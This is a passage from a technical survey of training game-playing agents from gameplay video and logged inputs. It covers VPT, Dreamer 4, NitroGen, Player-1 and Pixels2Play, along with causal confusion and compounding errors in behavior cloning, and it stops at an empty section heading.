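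Much of this work uses Minecraft, a game in which players start with nothing in a randomly generated world and make tools that let them gather better materials. They chop trees for logs, turn the logs into planks and sticks, and build a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or 24,000 steps of mouse and keyboard input, so the sequence is a convenient measure of how far a model gets.

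### Inferring a key from its effect

Researchers at OpenAI found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how they turned part of it into training data. They first paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse movements. They then used these labeled recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment in a stretch of video. The model works on finished recordings, so it can use frames from after the action as well as before it.

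The researchers then filtered out unsuitable footage, such as videos with the player's face in a corner, and ran the model on the remaining 70,000 hours. They trained a policy by behavior cloning on the inferred actions. The policy received only past frames, because a player can't see future frames.

Bayes' rule shows why inferring a past key is easier than predicting the next one. If a player was in state s and then reached state s', the probability that the player took action a is

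p(a|s,s') = π(a|s) · p(s'|s,a) / Σ_b π(b|s) · p(s'|s,b)

where the sum covers every action b that the player might have taken. Suppose that half of all players turn left at a fork in a tunnel. A policy can't do better than to give each direction 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. An inverse dynamics model also has the next frame. If the view swings left 99% of the time when players turn left and 1% of the time when they turn right, the model can be 99% sure which way the player turned, and its average loss is only 0.08 bits. It can do this without any idea of why the player went that way. If a different group of players turned left only 10% of the time, the same evidence would still make it 92% likely that the player had turned left.

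Baker and colleagues give the same reason, that a game's mechanics are usually far simpler than the range of things people do in it. In their tests, the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy to reach the same accuracy.

The formula also shows where the method fails. If an action has no visible effect, such as pressing jump in mid-air, p(s'|s,a) is the same for that action as for doing nothing. The model then can't distinguish the two from the video, so its prediction between them depends only on the habits of the people who supplied the labels. These errors should do little harm to the cloned policy as long as the key really has no effect.

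The best inverse dynamics model was trained on 1,962 labeled hours. On new recordings by the same group of players, it reached 90.6% accuracy on keys and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements. Far fewer hours would have been enough, because policies cloned from the labels of models trained on less data began crafting once those models had at least 10 labeled hours, improved quickly up to about 100, and changed little after that. The researchers estimated that the necessary labels would cost about $2,000.

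In the same way, a small labeled set could establish what the boost button does in the toy car game, and unlabeled video would then show how thousands of people use it.

### What the copied policy could do

The policy had half a billion parameters. Baker and colleagues let it play 2,500 games of an hour each in new worlds, without instructions about what to do. It chopped down trees, made planks and sometimes a crafting table, hunted animals, ate food, swam, killed zombies and took items from village chests. It also learned "pillar jumping", in which a player rises on a column by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath.

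Nobody specified these skills, but all are common in the videos, so copying is enough to explain them. Some are still hard to learn any other way. To get a single log, for example, a player must hold the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A policy that chose at random between attacking and not attacking would do this with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, less than one in a quintillion.

The policy used its skills much less often than people do. It made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. It never made a wooden pickaxe. One likely reason is that the videos show people exploring, building and fighting, and a policy that copies all of them seldom sticks with one project long enough to finish it.

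Further training on narrower recordings supports this explanation. The researchers tried two sets, and measured how many times more of each item the policy then collected or made:

| Further training on | Logs | Planks | Crafting tables | New kinds of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web videos of the first minutes of a game | 4.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 | None |
| Paid players building a house in ten minutes | 7 | 59 | 213 | Wooden and stone tools |

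A 213-fold increase from 0.19 tables an hour would be about 40 an hour, which can't be right, so this comparison presumably used a lower starting rate. The appearance of new tools is clearer evidence. According to OpenAI, the policy trained on house-building also sometimes built a basic shelter.

The policy evidently kept learning things that didn't show in its action predictions or its ordinary play. Its loss when predicting actions in the paid players' recordings began to rise after seven of the 30 passes through the data, and its play stopped improving about a third of the way through training. But later versions still did better than earlier ones after further training on house-building.

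### Adding a reward

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning in the real game. The policy received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe and had ten minutes per game. Training took about 1.3 million games, or 194,000 hours of play.

The result depended on what the policy could do at the start. A network with random settings occasionally got sticks by breaking leaves and never learned to collect logs reliably. The policy cloned from all 70,000 hours learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the iron. The version with further training on the first minutes of games went all the way:

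| Item obtained within ten minutes | Policy after reinforcement learning | Human players with the same goal |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | more than 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The policy had practiced this exact task far more than any person, so beating people at the first two items isn't evidence of greater general skill. The experiment shows how cloning and rewards can complement each other. A reward can strengthen only what a policy sometimes does, and cloning made the first steps common enough to earn rewards.

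Cloning also taught the policy later skills that it rarely had a chance to use. For example, it had copied people using furnaces but almost never got far enough to need one. Practicing the early steps could have erased these skills, so the researchers penalized the policy for behaving too differently from the cloned one. Without the penalty, it never got past collecting logs and making planks, sticks and crafting tables.

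### Learning Minecraft's dynamics

VPT's training doesn't require its policy to predict what an action will do. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a model trained to predict Minecraft's next frame from past frames and actions. It was trained on 2,541 hours of the paid players' recordings that OpenAI had released. The model has 2 billion parameters, uses up to 9.6 seconds of past video, and runs in real time on one graphics processor. It generates frames much as MIRA does.

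To find out how many of those hours need labels, the researchers trained versions on all the video but gave them the actions for only part of it. They then had each version continue recorded clips from the recorded actions and compared the result with the real footage. They used two standard measures of image similarity, PSNR, which compares individual pixels, and SSIM, which compares local structure. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them:

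| Actions available in training | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |

The 100 hours make up only 4% of the recordings. They were also the first hours in the dataset, so they came from fewer players and worlds than a random sample would have. So few hours are enough because video alone teaches a model what can happen next, such as the view turning left or right. The model then needs the labels only to learn which input causes each of these changes. VPT's inverse dynamics model has to learn the same connections, and about 100 hours were enough for it too.

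Hafner and colleagues also tested whether what a model learns about the effects of actions carries over to places where it had no action labels. Two regions of Minecraft look very different from its ordinary landscape. The Nether is full of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The researchers trained a model on video from everywhere but gave it actions only for the ordinary landscape. In the Nether and the End, it still achieved 76% of the possible gain in PSNR and 80% in SSIM.

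This is generalization, although the model was trained on video of these regions. An earlier model trained without that video generated poor images there. The test also used the recorded players' actions, and many of these were probably walking and looking around, which change the view in the same way everywhere. High scores therefore don't guarantee that the model predicts the effects of actions specific to the Nether.

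In a more demanding test, a person played inside each model and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, digging a pit and riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4, five in an earlier Minecraft simulator called Oasis, and none in another called Lucid. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it soon added large structures the player hadn't built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion". It resembles MIRA's unwanted boost at kickoff, since people who place a few blocks usually go on to place more. Dreamer 4 mostly avoided this error, but the items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

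### Practicing inside the model

Once they had a model of the game, Hafner and colleagues trained a policy without letting it play real Minecraft. They first gave the network outputs that predict the player's next action and whether a given task has just succeeded. The action output is an ordinary cloned policy. They took the tasks and successes from a log of game events that came with the recordings.

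The policy then practiced inside the world model, starting from recorded moments. It chose an action, the world model generated the next frame, and the process repeated. The network estimated the reward R that each imagined sequence would bring and compared it with v, the reward it had predicted. Training made an action more likely if R − v was positive and less likely if it was negative. As in VPT, a penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one.

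Practice of this kind can go wrong if the world model predicts success too readily, as many of the robot simulators in *MiraBench* did. To guard against this, the researchers prevented the predicted frames from depending on the task, so the model couldn't generate a diamond just because the policy's task was to find one. They also trained the frame predictions on a random sample of all recordings, without the extra clips of successful play that they used for cloning.

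They then tested the policies in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. The columns show OpenAI's VPT policy after further training on videos of the first minutes of games, a policy cloned from scratch on the paid players' recordings, a policy cloned on top of the world model, and that same policy after practice:

| Item obtained | VPT | Cloned from scratch | Cloned on top of the world model | After practice in the world model |
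|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 53.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 0.1% | 26.5% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 4.3% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 0.6% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Comparing the last two columns shows most clearly what practice adds, because the network and the recordings are the same in both. Practice made little difference to the early steps, which the cloned policy already did well, but it raised success with the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. The diamond figure represents seven games out of 1,000, which is unlikely to be luck but is too few for a precise rate.

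This is also some of the best evidence that a model trained on recorded play has learned how actions affect a game. During practice, the policy tries actions that the recorded player did not take. If the world model were often wrong about their effects, the policy would have learned tricks that work only in the model, and it should have done worse in the real game. But the imagined games begin at recorded moments, and the penalty keeps the policy close to human play, so the model needs to be accurate only in situations close to those in the recordings.

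Learning the dynamics seems to help even before any practice. A policy cloned on top of the world model made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, compared with 0.6% for one cloned from scratch. Part of that gap may come from the amount of data, since the world model learned from all the recordings and the policy cloned from scratch learned only from clips relevant to the tasks. But a policy cloned on top of Gemma 3, a general model of images and text trained on much more data, reached only 11.2%. Learning to predict what happens next in Minecraft was apparently better preparation for playing it than broad knowledge of images and text.

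Telling the agent what to do mattered even more than practice. During the tests, a fixed list guided the policy through 25 steps, from mining ten logs to looking for diamonds. A policy trained on top of the world model without tasks made a stone pickaxe in 38.4% of games instead of 89.4%, and an iron pickaxe in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. So the agent didn't discover the route to a diamond itself, and its results didn't come from the recordings of keys and frames alone.

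VPT had no such list, and the table leaves out the version trained on house-building, which did make stone tools, so comparing the first column with the last is unfair. It is fairer to compare the last column with a policy cloned from scratch without tasks, which made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of games. VPT trained on the 70,000 hours of video left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they count all 270,000 hours that OpenAI found.

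Dreamer 4 is still much worse at finding diamonds than the people it learned from. In OpenAI's tests, people found a diamond within ten minutes in 15% of attempts, and the VPT policy did so in almost 20% after practice in the real game. An earlier version of Dreamer needed no human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Minecraft agent trained without them found diamonds within 100 million steps of real play, although the crafting controls were simplified. Practice inside a learned model is most useful where real practice is slow or dangerous, as it often is with robots.

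### Choosing a future, then the keys

A model can also learn from unlabeled video which situations lead to which others. The robotics company Pantograph did this for Minecraft with Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model described in *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026). The method treats a later frame of a video as the goal of the earlier part, so every recording becomes an example of reaching a goal. From these examples, Pan learns roughly how likely a given goal frame is to appear later. This step needs no action labels, and a smaller labeled dataset then teaches Pan which keys to press.

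Pantograph reports that its model, Pan, can fight, build structures to match a picture, and reach goals unlike any in its training. The probabilities Pan learns depend on the players as well as the game, since a skilled builder is more likely to finish a tower. Pantograph addresses this by having the model infer the players' skill from the video.

An inverse dynamics model can also supply the actions for robots. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) used a world model to generate video of a robot doing a task, then an inverse dynamics model to work out the movements that would produce it. On tasks absent from the training data, this raised the success rate from nearly zero to 47%. The world model's predictions were therefore often good enough to act on, and the main difficulty was turning them into movements.

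### Reading the controller on the screen

An inverse dynamics model has to learn what each button does, so it needs labeled play from every game, or at least from similar ones. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for such labeled play by collecting videos in which the player's software draws a controller in a corner of the screen and highlights each button as the player presses it. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, made these displays popular, and other players have adopted them.

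The researchers found 71,000 hours of gameplay video with the player's controller shown on screen. Their software located the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a network then read the buttons and joysticks. They trained the network on 8 million artificial examples, made by drawing controllers in known positions over game footage. In six games for which they had recorded the true inputs, the network read buttons with 96% accuracy and explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. Unlike VPT's method, this method can recover a press that has no visible effect in the game.

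The dataset contains 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, with the on-screen controller covered so that the policy couldn't read the button presses from it. It leaves out stretches in which the player was inactive more than half the time, because a policy trained on everything chose to do nothing too often. This filter is reasonable for cloning, but a world model trained on the same data would have less chance to learn what happens when a player does nothing, which is where MIRA has trouble.

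The policy, NitroGen, has 500 million parameters. It takes a single frame and outputs the next 16 steps of controller input. Magne and colleagues tested it five times on each of 30 tasks across ten games. It completed a fair number of the tasks without extra training on any particular game, and did about as well in randomly generated levels as in fixed levels, which it might have memorized.

To test transfer to an unseen game, they left one game out of the training data, then gave the policy a limited amount of further training on that game. The baseline was an identical network that trained only on the new game, with the same recordings and computing time. They did this with two games:

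| New game | Kind of task | Relative gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Roguelike viewed from above | Average over different amounts of data | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Average over different amounts of data | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Navigation | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, 30 hours of data | Tasks particular to the game | 5% |

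These are relative gains, so a 52% improvement on a baseline of 40% would bring success to about 61%. The game is "unseen" only during the first stage of training. The policy carried over much of what it had learned about fighting and moving around, which work similarly in many action games, but it gained almost nothing on mechanics specific to one game. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the recordings, more than any other genre, which probably helps explain why the second game benefited more.

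NitroGen seems to have learned a large collection of reactions that suit many games rather than a general method for working out how a new game responds. A general method would probably have produced larger gains on the unfamiliar mechanics. Magne and colleagues describe NitroGen as a fast-reacting model that can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

### Practice after copying

*NitroGen* and VPT's first stage show what a model can learn by copying play from a large amount of video. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with only 16.4 hours of demonstrations from 172 games and added practice. It used the 9-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a model that already handles text and images. Another AI model wrote a goal for each recording and an explanation for each action, and Qwen learned to produce both the explanation and the action.

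The two models then practiced aiming, combat, driving, navigation and crafting in 16 small games that the researchers had programmed for the purpose. The games awarded points automatically, and their colors, layouts, cameras and controls varied at random. Neither model practiced in Minecraft, but the demonstrations included some Minecraft play.

The main test was 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each:

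| Model | Stage | Combat | Harvesting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | Before training on games | 11.8% | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| 9 billion | After demonstrations | 12.5% | 6.6% | 10.5% |
| 9 billion | After practice | 52.3% | 10.4% | 38.3% |
| 35 billion | Before training on games | 8.7% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 35 billion | After demonstrations | 30.3% | 9.5% | 23.4% |
| 35 billion | After practice | 55.6% | 12.0% | 41.0% |

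Practice improved the smaller model's overall success rate by almost 28 percentage points, and about 95% of that gain came from combat tasks. The averages imply that two-thirds of the tasks involve combat, and five of the 16 practice games involve fighting. Aiming at a moving enemy is much the same skill in any game, while harvesting depends on Minecraft's rules about which tool works on which material. NitroGen's gains followed a similar pattern, although it learned by copying and these models learned by practice.

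The benefits were less consistent in other games. In a set of first-person shooting tests, the smaller model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but its score for fighting on the move fell from 0.53 to 0.30. On 170 tasks in 34 other games, the success rate rose from 13.1% to 15.9%, a difference of about 14 attempts out of 510, which could be due to chance.

Demonstrations alone did little for the smaller model, but they made practice much more effective. On a subset of 100 Minecraft tasks, its success rate was 17.7% after demonstrations alone, 16.7% after practice alone, and 51.7% after demonstrations followed by practice. OpenAI also found with VPT that reinforcement learning worked only after cloning. Practicing on more games also helped. With the same total number of practice rounds, the success rate was 39.3% after training on two games and 51.7% after training on all 16, perhaps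 partly because the larger set was more likely to include something like Minecraft's fights.

The record of play here was only 16.4 hours long, so these results don't show that practice is better than a large record. Ouyang and colleagues did test NitroGen on the same Minecraft tasks, and it failed all 2,400 attempts. But NitroGen can't take instructions, so they couldn't specify which task it should do, and it was trained on play with controllers rather than a mouse and keyboard.

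### Clips that come with the buttons

General Intuition, which helped build MIRA, has access to a very large record of gameplay that includes the players' inputs. Its sister company Medal runs a service for sharing gameplay clips. According to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), users have uploaded billions of clips, and the videos include a log of which buttons the player pressed and when.

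According to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act*, Pim de Witte, who runs General Intuition, thinks inferring actions from video alone is not enough. He argues that logged actions let a model separate what it causes from what happens around it. The kickoff example supports him in the extreme case, where no actions are available. But VPT and Dreamer 4 both suggest that about 100 hours of logged play are enough to make unlabeled video of one game useful. Logs for billions of clips should help most with button presses that have no visible effect and with games for which nobody has collected labels.

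De Witte says General Intuition's models can act in real time in environments they have never encountered (Takahashi, 2026, *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*). The company has also shown a game-trained model controlling a four-legged robot after further training on eight minutes of robot data. Silicon Canals describes this demonstration as the company's main proof that the approach works.

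The public evidence for both claims is the company's own account. No technical report on these models appears to be available, so it is unclear how often they succeed, what counts as a new environment, or how well a simpler method would do. The robot result is also hard to interpret without knowing what the model controls. If the robot's own software handles the walking, the model only has to choose a direction and speed, which is close to what a player does with a joystick. It would help to run a comparison like the one in *NitroGen*, training an identical network on the same eight minutes without earlier training on games and counting how often each network gets the robot where it should go.

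## Recorded keys and mouse movements: reacting to the screen or repeating the last input

Exact logs of keys and mouse movements remove the need to guess what a player pressed, but a model can often predict the inputs without using the screen. People hold keys down for many frames at a time, so the last input is a good guide to the next one. If a player presses or releases the forward key once a second on average, in a recording with 20 frames a second, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time. A model that instead gives a change a probability of 5% on every frame has a loss of 0.29 bits per frame, so using the screen can lower the loss by at most that much. When playing, this model would start and stop at random, regardless of what was on the screen.

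Yue and colleagues, who released the 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games, studied whether larger models and more data make a cloned policy rely on the screen instead of repeating the last input. The title of their paper, *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, states their conclusion, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Their work also responds to two long-known failures of behavior cloning.

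### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but the first network's images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second's have the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, which happens only after someone has braked.

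Testing the first network on new recordings wouldn't expose the problem. A human is driving in those recordings too, and a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light remains a good predictor. Once the network drives, its own actions control the light, so if it isn't braking, the light stays off and the network continues not to brake.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in several simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the Atari game Pong, they printed that action as a number in a corner of the image. The network trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than the one trained without it, but scored fewer points when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in Grand Theft Auto V, in which adding the car's past positions cut the prediction error from 0.99 to 0.83 but raised the number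 of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5.

Their remedy is to train one network while hiding different inputs at random, so that it can act as many policies, each using a different subset of the inputs. They then find the best subset by letting these policies play or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Both methods need information from outside the original recordings.

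### How small errors build up

The other failure is the one that Pomerleau foresaw, in which a policy's errors compound once it leaves the recorded path. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. If ε is the policy's error rate in situations that the expert visits, T is the number of steps, and each step costs at most 1, then

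J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the total expected cost. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can spoil.

For example, take a policy that acts 20 times a second and makes one mistake in 10,000 steps as long as it stays in familiar situations. The table compares a policy that recovers from each mistake at once with one that never recovers and gets every later step wrong:

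| Length of play | Steps | Wrong steps, immediate recovery | Wrong steps, no recovery | Most the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 200 | 0.02 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 minute | 1,200 | 0.12 | 69 | 144 |
| 10 minutes | 12,000 | 1.2 | about 5,000 | 12,000 |

Without recovery, playing six times as long produces about 35 times as many wrong steps. (In the last row T²ε would be 14,400, but there are only 12,000 steps to get wrong.) Real games lie between the two cases because a player who runs into a wall can usually turn around, though a cloned policy can do so only if it has learned how.

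The best-known solution is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They let the policy play, collect the expert's choice of action in the situations it reaches, add these choices to the training data, and train again. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its performance over T steps falls short of the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one mistake can worsen the result if the expert takes over right afterwards. When experts can recover quickly, u is small, and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T.

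Later theory is more favorable to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the model's shortfall against the expert need not grow faster than the length of the task, even without an expert to consult. This holds for policies trained with the usual logarithmic loss, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the model can represent the expert's policy. The older bound still holds for a given error rate, but training with this loss controls errors over a whole game better than the older analysis assumed. Human players vary, however, and Foster and colleagues show that for experts who vary, growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable.

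Errors can grow even faster with continuous controls such as a mouse. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) discusses a proof that they can grow exponentially when a policy learns by minimizing its distance from the expert's action, and shows that they don't have to in systems where small deviations die out. Yue and colleagues instead sort mouse movements into bins, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, and train their model to predict the bin.

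### Hiding the past inputs and restoring them

The Pixels2Play model plays from a 192-by-192-pixel image and runs 20 times a second on a consumer graphics card. In *Learning to play*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2025) explain why an earlier version played badly until they hid its past keyboard and mouse inputs. Seeing those inputs lowered its loss even on new recordings, but the model largely ignored the screen. Hiding them caused a problem in shooting games, where people adapt to an unfamiliar mouse by noticing how far the view turned after their last movement, which a model can't do if it doesn't know its last movement.

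The 2026 version receives the past inputs again. Yue and colleagues found that without them the model acted continuously, whereas people hold one direction for several seconds or pause to look around. They credit more data and a small extra network, the action decoder, with limiting how much the model copies its past inputs. The decoder turns a single output of the main network into a full set of keys, mouse buttons and mouse movements. All the models in the scaling experiments use it, so we can't tell from those experiments how much of the improvement came from the decoder.

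### A braking problem with five inputs

Before testing the large models, Yue and colleagues built a toy version of the brake-light problem. One input is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead, another is 1 if the brake was on in the previous step, and three more are random noise. The network outputs the probability of braking. In the training data, a perfect driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Obstacles stay for several steps, so the light usually agrees with the right action:

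| Obstacle | Brake light | Situation | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | Open road | Don't brake |
| Yes | Off | An obstacle has just appeared | Brake |
| Yes | On | The obstacle is still there | Brake |
| No | On | The obstacle has just gone | Don't brake |

Only the second and fourth rows distinguish the cause of braking from its effect, so the researchers compare the network's output in these two:

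c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

If the network is equally likely to brake in both, c is 0. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, c is 2.2, and for a perfect policy c is infinite.

The first network tested was linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the inputs and converts it to a probability. A large weight on the obstacle and zero weight on everything else would solve the problem, but the network made no progress toward this solution. All the networks with nonlinear layers learned an approximately correct policy, and those with more layers learned it faster.

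The linear result is puzzling, and the paper doesn't explain it. Both decisive situations occur in the training data whenever an obstacle comes or goes, and the loss of a linear network like this one has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. With a suitable learning rate and enough time, the network should learn to handle both situations. The lack of progress therefore probably reflects slow learning under these settings rather than a limit of linear networks.

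Depth may help because an input's influence in a deep network depends on the product of weights in successive layers. Each weight changes faster when the others are large, so an input with a small lead over the rest extends it. The obstacle always predicts braking correctly and the light only usually does, so the network should come to rely on the obstacle. The same would happen in a deep network with no nonlinear layers, but the researchers don't report testing one, so it's unclear whether depth or nonlinearity made the difference.

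### Changing the pictures but not the keys

A commercial game has no single obstacle to switch on and off, so the large-scale test is cruder. The researchers take a recorded sequence and replace each frame, with a probability of one half, by a frame from a different scene in the same game. They leave the record of past inputs unchanged. Then they measure how far the model's predictions shift at ten points in the sequence:

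score = Σ KL( f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a) )

Here f(o, a) is the model's prediction from the original frames o and past inputs a, and õ is the altered set of frames. The sum covers the ten points in each of 32 sequences. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the forward key's predicted probability stays at 90% after the swap, that key adds nothing to the score. If it falls from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.37. A model that only copies the last input would score zero.

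Yue and colleagues trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters on between 6% and 100% of a fixed set of about 500 million frames, or 7,000 hours. They scored each model at the point in training where its loss on new recordings was lowest. The score generally rose with both model size and the amount of data, but this trend did not hold for the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames, or about 420 hours.

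The differences between models were much larger than the measurement noise, so the trend is real. Its implications for causal reasoning are less clear, because the score measures how much a model depends on the screen, not whether it uses the screen correctly. A model that turned left at every wall where players turn right could score as high as one that turned right.

In the paper's experiments, the score kept rising during training even after a model had begun to overfit and its predictions on new recordings were getting worse. Memorizing which action goes with which image makes a model depend heavily on the image but doesn't help it in new situations. At some points in training, the 600-million-parameter model scored higher when trained on 30 million frames than on 500 million. Models with more data can also train for longer before they overfit, and longer training itself raises the score,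 so part of the apparent benefit of more data may come from training time.

The team had already found that its models reacted to irrelevant details of the screen image. The training videos were compressed and live games were not, and the training and live-play software shrank images with slightly different functions. People couldn't see the difference between the two functions, but the mismatches changed the model's output substantially. Early models that looked promising on recordings often did nothing in a live game. The team reduced the problem by using the same resizing function for both and by training on images with random blur, noise and color changes.

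Larger models trained on more play seem to rely more on the screen and less on their past inputs. They also predict new recordings better, so they are probably using much of the extra information from the screen well. Yue and colleagues recommend considering the score and the test loss together. They could test causal understanding more directly in the two small games they programmed for evaluation, where they control everything on the screen. They could keep the past inputs fixed, add or remove one obstacle, and check whether the model's action changes as it should.

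Scaling also can't remove every form of causal confusion. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in robotics. A large model proposes a movement b, a person overrides it with movement h, and a small network learns the correction, h − b. If the small network receives b as an input, it can produce the −b part by copying, but must then learn all of h from the scene. Adding its correction to the proposal cancels b, so the result makes no use of what the large model has learned. Guo and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to cloning the person from scratch, however large the dataset. They solve this by withholding b from the small network, much as covering the dashboard solved the brake-light problem.

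### What more data buys

For the largest Pixels2Play model, Yue and colleagues fitted the loss on new recordings with the formula

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

where L∞ = 1.111, α = 0.2336 and D_c = 17. The loss is the model's perplexity for the keyboard, roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing among, so 1 would mean perfect prediction. L∞ is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited data.

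The paper defines D as the number of training frames but gives no unit for D_c, and the predicted loss depends heavily on whether D_c's value of 17 means frames or, say, millions of frames. The unit cancels out in comparisons between datasets. Doubling the data cuts the part of the loss above L∞ by 15% (2^−0.2336 ≈ 0.85), and halving that part takes about 19 times as much data. Going from the smallest dataset to the full one (a 17-fold increase) cuts it by 48%. The fit uses three constants for five dataset sizes, so it summarizes these experiments well but is unreliable for predicting the loss with 100,000 hours of data.

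Lower loss doesn't guarantee better play, either. The team trained another 600-million-parameter model, first on about ten times as much unlabeled video, for which the inputs had to be inferred, and then on the human recordings. Its loss on new recordings was substantially lower than the ordinary version's, but human judges did not significantly prefer its play.

### How well the models play

The evaluation combined the two purpose-built games, a hovercraft race and a simple shooter, with commercial games. In the commercial games, judges who didn't know which model was playing counted faults such as hitting walls, missing targets and standing idle. The last column below averages the published fault scores over 18 runs in DOOM and Quake:

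| Parameters | Layers | Seconds per lap | Hits scored minus hits taken | Faults per 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 41.1 | 25.3 | 6.7 |
| 300 million | 20 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 6.4 |
| 600 million | 9 | 38.1 | 26.5 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 22 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 4.2 |

The fault counts are the best evidence that larger models play better. The gap in faults between the smallest and largest models is nearly three times its standard error. The lap times are weaker evidence of the same trend, and the differences in the shooter are small enough to be due to chance.

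The table also weakens the parallel with the toy experiment, where deeper networks did better. Total size seems to matter more than depth here, because the biggest drop in faults comes between the second and third models, even though the number of layers falls from 20 to 9 while each layer becomes twice as wide.

Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players, but these tests compare the models only with each other. A video shows the model competing well against a person in at least one match. Supporting the broader claim would require the judges to count faults in human play as well, without knowing which videos showed people.

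### Buttons in a maze

A cloned policy can play smoothly and still miss a necessary step. In one Quake maze, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to open a door. Yue and colleagues report that the model pressed all three in only about 20% of trials without instructions, and in about 80% with the instruction "press the red button". They ran each condition five times, so these figures probably represent one success and four successes, but all four sizes of model did better with the instruction.

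They attribute the failure to how people press the buttons. Many of the recorded players pressed them while turning around, so the press hardly stands out from the rest of the movement. A model that follows the same path but misses the button matches the recording almost perfectly. In a minute of play, it might predict 1,190 of 1,200 frames correctly and still be unable to leave the room. The loss weights the ten missed frames the same as any others, although everything afterwards depends on them.

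The instruction helps because it supplies the player's purpose, which the keys and screen don't show. A commercial AI model wrote the training instructions by watching the recordings and inferring what each player was trying to do. Pixels2Play can follow only simple instructions similar to these. Its success with the buttons shows that it can connect the words with an action, but it doesn't show that Pixels2Play knows the buttons open the door. If it knew that, it would have had a reason to press them without being told.

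### Human corrections

In the team's simplified version of DAgger, a person steers the policy back when it gets stuck. Training uses only the person's actions as labels, since the policy would otherwise learn to repeat the behavior that got it stuck. Because the person decides when to step in, small errors may go uncorrected, whereas DAgger obtains the expert's choice even where nothing looks wrong.

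The corrections amount to at most about 83 hours of play, but they could still matter a great deal because they come from the situations that ordinary recordings lack. In the Manhattan experiments, a model trained on routes full of wrong turns could handle detours that models trained on efficient routes could not. Yue and colleagues don't report how the policy plays without the corrections, so the size of their effect is unknown. Training the same model with and without the corrections, then starting both from positions where earlier versions got stuck, would measure it.

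### New games and longer tasks

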